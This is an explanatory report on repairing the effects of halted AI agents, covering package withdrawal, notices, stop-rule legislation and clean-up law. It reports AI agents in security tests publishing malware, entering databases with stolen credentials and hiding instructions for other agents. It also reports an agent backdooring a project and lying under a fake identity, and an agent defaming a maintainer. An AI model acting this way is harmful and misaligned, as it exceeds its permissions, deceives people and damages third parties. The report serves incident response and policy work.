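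Even a fast removal can be too late for a popular package. In 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to new releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the releases, or about 780 a minute. Since people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version instead of one specified in advance. The estimate is rough because it compares a short attack with a weekly average, but it suggests that specifying a version protected about half of the installations.

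### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise against a fictional company and told the model that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the model uploaded a real malicious package to PyPI.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says the package was available for roughly an hour and ran on 15 systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) repeats these figures. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that PyPI had taken about 90 minutes to remove the package, but corrected this the next day to less than an hour. The corrected assessment has the best figures available. It also says that the model published three versions and confirms that the package ran on 15 systems.

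Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. If so, no ordinary user installed it. One vendor's scanner still exposed credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, but that could not secure the exposed credentials.

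Anthropic found the incident on 24 July, during a review it started after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 July it sent notices to the three organisations affected by this and two other incidents. It also gave PyPI's staff details to help them identify the package. The AI Incident Database notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the date of the upload, so outsiders can't tell how long the vendor went without a warning.

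In its July post, Anthropic said it was working on repairs with two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the activity, and was still trying to reach the third. It did not say which of them was the security vendor. By September it had notified everyone affected, but that does not show that the vendor has replaced its credentials or checked what the model did in its database.

### Twelve machines that still have the shop's package

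Suppose the shop's package is on PyPI, other machines install it 12 times an hour, and staff withdraw it at 14:30. The number of installations left behind is the rate multiplied by the time it was available:

12 per hour × 1 hour = 12

If each installation was on a different machine, 12 machines still have the package after its withdrawal. Six installed it before the agent was halted at 14:00, and six more installed it in the half hour between the halt and the withdrawal, an average of one for every five minutes of delay.

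The number of machines with version 2.4.1 can also grow after 14:30. If three of the 12 machines belong to three different companies whose lockfiles list that version, and each company starts two new servers a day, six more servers could still install it every day after a yank.

Download counts only roughly indicate how many machines received a package. Security scanners and repeated builds inflate the counts, as the 15 systems in Anthropic's case suggest. Mirrors lower them, because a company may download a package once and supply it to 40 machines. The shop's 12 downloads could therefore mean two machines that matter or more than fifty.

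### The order of response

Staff should normally take these steps in order:

1. Block further uploads, and block the bad version on the shop's own machines.
2. Withdraw the version from the registry.
3. Publish an advisory.
4. Release a safe version.
5. Trace the installations.
6. Replace exposed secrets.

If the package contains one of the shop's own keys, staff should revoke the key immediately, before they withdraw anything. Rust's *cargo-yank(1)* gives the same advice, because nobody can tell whether someone has already copied a published key, and yanking a package does not stop further downloads.

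Staff disable the agent's publishing token and any pipeline that releases packages automatically. Otherwise, another program may upload a new version while they are withdrawing the last one. Claude Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. PyPI recommends short-lived publishing tokens and an approval step before each release. The approval step would have given someone at the shop a chance to refuse the 13:30 upload.

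Partners can protect themselves with a cooldown, a setting that makes their installers ignore any package published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM's malicious releases and the shop's package. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI suggests pairing it with a tool that looks for those fixes.

If version 2.4.1 only formats some orders badly, staff should yank it so that partners who have adjusted to the fault can still build their programs. If the release sends customer data to a stranger, staff should delete it and report it to PyPI.

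Yanking a release can also cause failures. In Rust, if a package requires version 1.5 of another and the only matching release is yanked, new projects can't use either package. The Rust project therefore advises publishing a compatible replacement first. The shop can yank immediately if version 2.4.0 still meets its partners' requirements. If it doesn't, staff have to choose between broken builds and a few more bad installations. For a dangerous package, they should accept the broken builds.

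Staff can reach the people whom a yank doesn't affect by publishing an advisory. Security tools compare lockfiles with public advisory databases and warn the owner of any match. The advisory should give the version number, the fingerprints of its files, the hour in which it was available and what the code does. It should also explain how to tell whether the code ran, since a partner who only downloaded it has much less to repair.

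The quickest way to release a safe version is usually to republish the code from 2.4.0 as 2.4.2. Partners without a lockfile will get it the next time they install, but those with one have to change their lockfiles. Both groups must then rebuild and restart their programs, because replacing a file on disk does not change code that is already running.

Sometimes nobody can publish under a package's original name, for instance because the only person with access has left. Sonatype's *Request for Comments* proposes letting a trusted outsider release an emergency fix on Maven Central in such cases. The faulty releases would stay in place, so their users would still have to upgrade.

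Public registries generally publish download counts but not who made the downloads, so staff need other ways to trace installations. The shop's package sends orders to the shop, and if each request includes a version number, staff can identify the partners who used version 2.4.1 from the server's log. They can also search public code for lockfiles that list that version and ask partners to check their mirrors, caches and container images.

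If the server log identifies seven of the 12 machines and two more partners answer the advisory, three machines are still unaccounted for. Staff should record them as unresolved and keep watching for requests from version 2.4.1, though a machine that installed the package but hasn't used it won't send any.

If the package may have read files on the machines that installed it, the owners of those machines have to replace every credential it could have reached. The publisher can't do this for them and can only tell them quickly and say exactly which files were at risk. Delay can let the damage spread to companies that never installed the package, because attackers use stolen publishing tokens to put malware into other packages, as PyPI explains.

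## Repairing effects on other organisations and people

Once a supplier has read an email from the shop's agent, the shop can tell the supplier what went wrong, but the supplier decides what to do about it and may already have acted on the email. Much the same is true of a partner that has installed the agent's package.

The other party also holds much of the evidence. The shop's tool log shows that the agent ordered goods, but only the supplier knows whether its warehouse has packed them. If the agent changed something inside the supplier's systems, the shop's staff need permission to change it back.

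### What staff can do about each effect

| Effect | Retract | Correct | Compensate | Only disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | Before delivery, or later if the service allows deletion | Write to every recipient | Pay for what a recipient did because of it | Forwarded copies |
| Public post | Delete it or ask the host to | Put a correction at the same address | Pay the costs of the person it harmed | Copies and quotations elsewhere |
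| Account | Close it through the service | Tell the people it dealt with who ran it | Pay for the service's extra work | Whatever it learned from them |
| Support ticket | Close it if nobody has acted | Tell the support staff what was wrong | Ask them to reverse the result, and pay any fee | Private details in the ticket |
| Disclosed data | Rarely possible | Correct any false details | Pay for new credentials or fraud monitoring | The disclosure itself |
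| Change in another firm's system | With the owner's permission | Give the owner a record of the change | Pay for the owner's repair | What the agent read there |

Closing a support ticket does not undo changes already made in response to it. Suppose the shop's agent opened a ticket asking the bank to raise the shop's daily payment limit. If the bank has already raised it, staff have to ask the bank to lower it again.

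If an agent has disclosed data, staff can ask the recipient to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing, but they can't check that every copy is gone. An agent may also collect another organisation's data. In the most serious of the three incidents that Anthropic found in its security tests, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Logs of such a run may contain the company's secrets, so the deployer and the company should agree on who may read the logs and when to delete them.

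### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents on simulated company networks 122 times in July 2026. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Most were part of a single line of activity by one agent running Claude Mythos 5.

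In the most serious run, the agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a code change that hid malware behind a working bug fix. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent also sent files to two maintainers under invented names. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to pose as another user who had found nothing wrong. The project's maintainer rejected the change.

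AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the agents' accounts, messages and code were still on GitHub. Some of that material was meant for other AI agents. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), mentions a fake bot message saying that an agent's malicious change had been approved. The agent had also hidden instructions for coding agents in a bug report. According to The Hacker News, they were invisible on the web page but readable by programs, so a clean-up has to search the underlying text as well as the page. In a separate run, an agent published an access token, which agents in three other runs found and used.

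AISI told GitHub about the incident, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, reports that GitHub said it had suspended the fake accounts. Working through GitHub was sensible because it controls the system and can reach its own users. AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm, but it was assessing its own incident. It planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

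Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. Deleting the false comments would not have corrected that belief and could have removed the proof that he was right. Reuters confirmed his account partly from archived GitHub messages. Before a host removes a conversation like this, it should save a copy and offer it to the people involved.

Neither AISI nor GitHub could repair one of the effects. A member of the public had run the agent's script in a container to see what it did. This briefly gave the agent control of the container, where it planted a program to collect GitHub tokens. The Hacker News reports that nobody retrieved anything the program collected, but only the container's owner could delete the program and check which tokens it might have read.

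AISI's report gives no account names, repository names or file fingerprints. This protects the people involved, but it also prevents outsiders from identifying the 145 repositories in which one agent had placed a malicious installer. A GitHub user who received no notice can't tell from the report whether they were unaffected or were affected but not notified. Publishing the fingerprints of the malicious files would have let people check without naming anyone.

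### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character, as Shambaugh recounts in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

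The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Its operator, who has come forward only anonymously, kept the agent running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment".

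People who read only the original post won't see an apology published on a different page. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to the agent's blog. People who had read his account or the full discussion were less likely to side with the agent. This is only his impression, and he had a stake in the matter, but it is a good reason to put a correction at the top of the false post itself.

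The false claims also spread when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error. Shambaugh asked it to restore the full text and state the exact reason for the retraction, because a vague statement could suggest that the whole story was false. He says some readers had already drawn that conclusion.

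He wanted the agent's record preserved for a similar reason. He asked the operator to shut the agent down but asked GitHub not to delete its account. He had also asked for the edit history of the file that defined the agent's personality, which could have shown whether a person or the agent wrote its more combative lines. The operator published a version of the file. But according to the agent's GitHub profile, as reported in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator was then deleting the machine the agent ran on, which would erase any earlier versions stored only there.

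Without those records, a deployer can't say much about the cause, even in an honest correction. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. A deployer issuing a correction should therefore say what it knows about who wrote the post, and avoid blaming the software alone unless its logs support that.

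A person harmed by a post should normally get to choose whether it is removed or given a marked correction. Some people will want it gone immediately, while others, like Shambaugh, will want to be able to prove what happened. The deployer can satisfy both wishes by saving a full copy, replacing the post with a short statement at the same address, and giving the copy to the person. The deployer should also write to any site that repeated the claims. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply, work that an identifiable operator could have done or paid for.

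### Organisations that are hard to reach

Shambaugh knew about the attack before the operator acted, but the organisations in Anthropic's case needed someone to tell them about the intrusions. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything, although the earliest incident was in April. The only clear record of an intrusion may have been in Anthropic's own transcripts, possibly for three months or longer.

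In its July post, Anthropic counted the third organisation as notified while still trying to reach it. A deployer's records should distinguish between notices that staff have sent and those that a person has acknowledged, because an email to a general enquiries address may sit unread while a stolen password still works.

If nobody answers, staff can telephone, try the security contact that many companies list on their websites, or ask the company's hosting provider to pass on a message. Many countries also have a national incident response team that can help. AISI had an easier task on GitHub, which could reach many of the people involved.

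Staff also have to decide whom to notify. Another Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. Writing to all of them would take weeks and mostly cause needless alarm, since a scan normally changes nothing. Staff could reasonably notify only those whose systems the agent entered or changed, or whose data it obtained, and answer the others if they ask. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check now whether they could reconstruct an agent's external contacts from their logs. A deployer that can't do this would not know whom to notify.

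### Who may clean another party's system

While a company isn't answering, the deployer may be able to fix the problem without the company's help. For example, the agent's log could contain a working password for the company's server and the exact location of a file the agent left there. The deployer's staff could log in and delete the file in a minute.

The people responsible for a halted agent should not undo its changes to another company's computers without that company's permission. Unauthorised access can be a crime even when it is meant to help. The clean-up could also destroy evidence or break a program that now depends on the changes, and it would look like a second intrusion in the company's logs.

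Even the US government has sought a court's approval for this kind of work. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a type of spyware, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had infected them, and many of the owners did not know. This version of PlugX could delete itself on command, and Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to send that command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. It then sent the command under nine warrants from a federal court and arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

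The warrants removed the need to ask permission from thousands of owners who did not know their machines were infected. They applied only to machines in the United States, and deleting PlugX did not repair whatever weakness had let it in. A private deployer can't get a search warrant, but it usually has only a few owners to contact, so asking them is more practical as well as safer. If the owner can't be found and the harm is serious, the deployer should go to the hosting provider or the police and give them what they need to act.

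Staff have more freedom with things that belong to the deployer. For example, they can withdraw a code change that the agent proposed using the company's own account, or use a supplier's website to cancel an order the agent placed. An account that the agent opened under a false name is a less clear case. Staff may have the password, but closing the account themselves could erase messages that the service needs for its investigation, so they should ask the service to close it.

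Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree on permissions in advance. The shop's contract with a supplier could let either side suspend the other's automated orders for a day, and it could name someone on each side who can approve a repair.

### The shop's 35 emails

Suppose each of the agent's 35 emails ordered 100 kettles that the shop doesn't want. Staff send a correction to every supplier at 14:30 and learn from the replies how far each order has gone.

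| Position at 14:30 | Suppliers | What the shop does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has acted | 21 | Nothing more | None |
| The supplier has packed the goods | 8 | Cancels and pays a $50 fee for each order | $400 |
| The goods are on the road | 4 | Returns them at $300 for each order | $1,200 |
| No reply | 2 | Telephones | Unknown |

The correction comes too late to stop deliveries from the four suppliers that have already shipped, so the shop has to agree with each one whether to return the kettles or keep and sell them.

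Staff should immediately send suppliers one line asking them not to act on the order, and explain later. If one more supplier ships every half hour, spending two hours on a careful explanation first would add four returns, or $1,200. Staff should write to each supplier separately, because a single message to all 35 would show them who their competitors are.

A supplier may reasonably distrust an email that contradicts an earlier one, because fraudsters send such emails too. The correction should come from a buyer the supplier knows, not from the account the agent used, and it should quote the order number. Staff also need to check whether the supplier uses a program to read incoming emails and create orders. Such a program may ignore a correction written in ordinary prose, in which case the shop will have to send a formal cancellation.

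### What to put in a notice

A notice should give the recipient enough information to start work without first asking what happened. This notice is for a supplier that may already have shipped the goods.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Our automated purchasing system sent you order 4417, for 100 kettles. Nobody here approved it. |
| When | It sent the order at 13:12 UK time today. We stopped the system at 14:00. |
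| What remains | The order may still be open in your records. We have blocked the account that sent it. |
| What to check | Please hold the goods if you still can, and look for any other orders from this account since 1 September. |
| Whom to contact | Call our head of purchasing on the number in your contract. |

If the agent entered the recipient's systems, the notice needs more technical detail, including the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the files it changed and the data it copied. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to suggest what a report on a compromised agent should record, including the agent's tool use, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and its communication with other agents. Most recipients won't need all of this, but the deployer should keep it in case an investigator asks for it.

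Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that the clocks of connected systems may disagree. Staff should therefore give the time zone and any request number, so that the recipient can find the right log entry even if the times differ by a few minutes. They add that incident reports can leak data. A notice should name the account whose password was exposed, but should not include the password itself or details of other victims.

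The recipient also needs a way to confirm that the notice is real. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A deployer that still controls one of its agent's accounts could offer the same proof, though calling a number the recipient already has is simpler.

Some facts will be missing when the first notice goes out. Staff should say which ones, for instance whether the agent copied a customer list, and give a date for the next update. Until then, the recipient should assume that the agent copied the list.

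## What current stop rules require

Rules on stopping AI systems cover shutdown in some detail but hardly cover clean-up. A prominent example is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The table compares it with four other texts: Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a shutdown clause that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in the UK, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and the EU AI Act. Only the EU AI Act is law, and its relevant articles do not apply yet.

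| Rule | Inference | Access | Pending work | Existing effects | Harm to others | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Users' access to the AI system | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Notice to users only | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy describes it | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Fast track blocked |
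| Sobel's clause | Yes | Only through the shutdown | Stops if its data centre does | The same | Incident report, but no repair | Probably not adopted |
| SB 1047's "full shutdown" | Yes, and training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 20 | Yes | Provider may disable or recall the system | Arguably | Doubtful | Notice to deployers and sometimes authorities | Applies from December 2027 |

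### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company operating such a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would therefore be exempt, but the company that runs its agent's model might not be.

Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also mentions throttling. The bill puts throttling on a separate list of graduated measures that the department must consider but need not require, along with moving a dependent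 operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Going back to an earlier version would change the model but would not restore the 1,800 database rows that the agent altered.

"Access" in the bill means people's access to the AI system. Neither list requires anyone to remove an agent's access to other systems, so a company could comply fully while the key that the shop's agent created still worked.

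The bill doesn't define "shut down". Its definition of an AI system includes tools that operate autonomously by using AI, and supporters such as Americans for Responsible Innovation read it as covering agents (*ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). But a harness often runs on the deployer's own machines, where the company that operates the model can't stop it.

After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to act. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (data recorded about its operation), tell operators and users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance with the order by audit, inspection or other forensic review, so a company could pass while a job its agent had scheduled was still copying customer data. The notice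 requirement would leave out the 35 suppliers who received the shop agent's emails, because they don't use the AI system.

The preserved telemetry could still help staff find the agent's effects. The bill's wording might also allow a clean-up order, since the department may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" the four listed steps. The department could argue that deleting a harmful job is proportionate too. The company would probably reply that the whole section concerns shutdown, and that it has no right to enter its customers' systems. Refusing an order to test this would be risky, because the penalty is up to $20 million a day and an appeal to the department doesn't suspend the order.

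A covered incident can be unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It can also be a "loss-of-control scenario", which has no minimum damage and only requires that the system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The PocketOS deletion might therefore qualify. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

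However, the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which gives a company a good counterargument.

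The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. He will be in the House Democratic leadership in the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. This improves the bill's chances, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

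### Kennedy's bill and other US proposals

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the switch as a way for AI companies to slow down or halt their own agents. Kennedy's public explanations cover the emergency stop but not repairs afterwards.

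In September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, according to the news outlet Anews. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that this "officially killed" the attempt. The objection ended only the shortcut, though, and the Senate could still consider the bill in the ordinary way until January.

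Two more bills, from Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They would stop companies from training or modifying covered systems, which is different from halting an agent already at work. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both bills went to committees and neither has become law.

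Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of covered models the developer controls, and the operation of any derivatives it controls. This definition excluded copies outside the developer's control. It also didn't cover a nightly job, which is neither a model nor a derivative of one, so the job could have kept running after a full shutdown.

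Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to maintain a shutdown capability.

### The proposed UK shutdown power

Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have given ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of an AI system used or deployed by a data centre, or of the whole data centre (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational compromise that posed a catastrophic risk.

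Shutting down a data centre can stop an agent's persistent effects as well as the agent itself. If the shop's six servers were there, they would stop, but so would every other customer's. The agent's effects elsewhere would continue, and some of the stopped servers and jobs might start again when the power returned.

Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence. These measures might include blocking the agent's account, but they needn't include correcting the records it had altered. A minister who believed that someone was breaking the regulations would have a broader power to take "any other action necessary to control the risk", which might include revoking a key or deleting a job. The High Court could order compensation, but only if an operator or provider applied to it, so this seems intended for companies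 harmed by a shutdown.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, so the Commons presumably did not adopt Sobel's clause. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted the Lords proposal, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

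On 19 October, the UK government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products. Such powers could help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but they would not require anyone to repair the effects.

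### "Safe state" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing what a halt leaves behind. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Providers must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define "safe state". Engineers use the term for a condition in which a machine poses no unacceptable danger. Switching a machine off may not put it in that condition. A train is usually safe once it has stopped, but a crane that stops with a load hanging over a pavement is not.

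The phrase could mean only that the agent has stopped and can't act again, or it could mean that the halt must also leave whatever the agent was working on in a harmless condition. If Article 14 applied to the shop's half-finished move of its order-tracking page and had the wider meaning, the provider would have needed a way to close the firewall and suspend the copying job as part of the halt.

The wider meaning fits engineering practice better. But the sentence is about the state in which the system halts, so even the wider meaning would probably cover only unfinished work, not an email the agent had sent the day before.

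Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of the system. If an AI system scores job applicants, a recruiter could reverse a rejection. The requirement is less clear for an agent that has already acted on its own decision. The Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and reversing a decision to delete a database does not restore the data.

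Article 20 requires the provider of a system that breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. "Recall" means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If an agent wrongly rejected 300 job applicants, the provider could satisfy Article 20 by disabling the agent. The article would not require anyone to reopen the applications, although employment or data protection law might.

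These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, they probably won't cover most coding and operations agents. An agent that manages a shop's servers, for example, is not high-risk just because it can do a lot of damage.

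### Official guidance on agents

Guidance for deployers puts more emphasis on undoing an agent's work, but it is mostly voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility of actions as one factor in assessing an agent's risk, and recommends human approval before irreversible actions. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency while security practices for agents are still developing.

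This advice should reduce the number of effects that staff can't undo, but it doesn't require deployers to roll back changes. A deployer can assess reversibility carefully, halt its agent and still leave every reversible change in place.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, it asked the public for information on securing AI agents, including how far methods for undoing unwanted actions were in use. Its general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and to include incident response and recovery in their monitoring plans. A deployer could reasonably treat revoking an agent's keys as part of decommissioning, but the framework leaves those details to the deployer.

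### Objections to kill-switch mandates

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects that a kill-switch mandate would create a false baseline of safety. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models. Thierer's objection is persuasive if people take a working switch as proof that an agent can do no lasting harm. For example, a switch would not have restored PocketOS's data.

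Supporters of the UK powers present them as a last resort, not as a substitute for other safeguards. Clement-Jones called his proposal a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. This fairly answers the claim that a switch is useless, but Thierer's worry remains because a company could still advertise compliance as safety.

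Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could add further delay. He described the switch as just an emergency shut-off and stressed that the companies would control it.

The thresholds of $100 million and $500 million in Lieu's bill would exclude most software firms, which partly addresses Paul's point. But prescription software may run on a model that exceeds both thresholds, and shutting down that model would stop the software too. The bill requires the department to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but this would help only if the hospital had a backup ready.

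Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory switches for agents would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US encryption device whose keys the government could obtain, and critics feared that others could exploit this access. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests.

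The comparison is imperfect because Lieu's bill leaves the controls with the companies and lets the government issue orders. Still, anyone who broke into a company's shutdown system could stop every service that relied on it, and perhaps leave thousands of agents' tasks half finished. Companies can already cut off their own models, so the bill would add less risk than the critics suggest, unless it led them to build a faster or more centralised switch.

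Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Congressman Ted Lieu's bill covers who would use it and when in reasonable detail, but covers what it would shut off in much less. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (quoted in Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

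In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Any agent using them could have lost access partway through a task. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that no coherent framework governs when the government may issue such an order.

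## Clean-up duties in environmental and product recall law

The stop rules hardly mention repair, but older environmental and recall laws have required companies to clean up for decades. Environmental law deals mainly with harm that stays in one place, such as waste in the ground, while recall law deals with dangerous products that have reached many owners, such as heaters that catch fire. Legislators wrote neither with agents in mind, and an altered database row or a leaked key generally falls outside both. Still, these laws show what a clean-up duty has to specify and where it tends to fail.

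### Urgent and lasting repairs under Superfund

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after severe contamination was found at sites such as Love Canal in New York. It allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up hazardous substances itself or to make the responsible parties do it.

The U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions* distinguishes two kinds of clean-up. A removal action deals with immediate danger, for instance by fencing off a site, bringing in drinking water or temporarily moving people out. A remedial action is meant to be permanent, such as digging out contaminated soil or sealing it under clay.

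Removals are quick partly because they skip most of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) explains that a removal paid for by the government's clean-up fund must generally end within a year and cost no more than $2 million. These limits prevent officials from using a series of removals to avoid the detailed study and public comment that a remedial action requires. If a remedy leaves waste on the site, the government must review the remedy every five years.

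At the shop, holding the message queue would be a removal action, and working out the right values for the 240 edited rows would be a remedial one. Staff can hold the queue on suspicion alone, but they need more evidence before overwriting a colleague's edit. Superfund's time limits are too long to apply here, since the shop's queue would be empty in 20 minutes.

Under Superfund's liability rules in *§ 9607* of the U.S. Code, the parties who may have to pay for a site's clean-up include its present owner and operator, whoever ran it when the waste arrived, and companies that arranged for the disposal. Courts have interpreted this liability as strict, so a party can owe money even if it was careful. It is also joint and several, so one party may have to pay the whole bill and then sue the others for their shares.

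A party can escape liability by proving that the sole cause was a natural disaster, a war or an outsider with whom it had no contractual relationship. In the last case, it must also show that it took due care. If a company ignores a clean-up order without good reason, it may owe punitive damages of up to three times what the fund spent as a result.

Under a law for agents similar to Superfund, a shop that uses an agent could not avoid liability by blaming the developer, because the two have a contract. The developer's terms of service would not protect the developer either, since under Superfund a contract can settle which party reimburses the other but can't remove either party's liability to the government.

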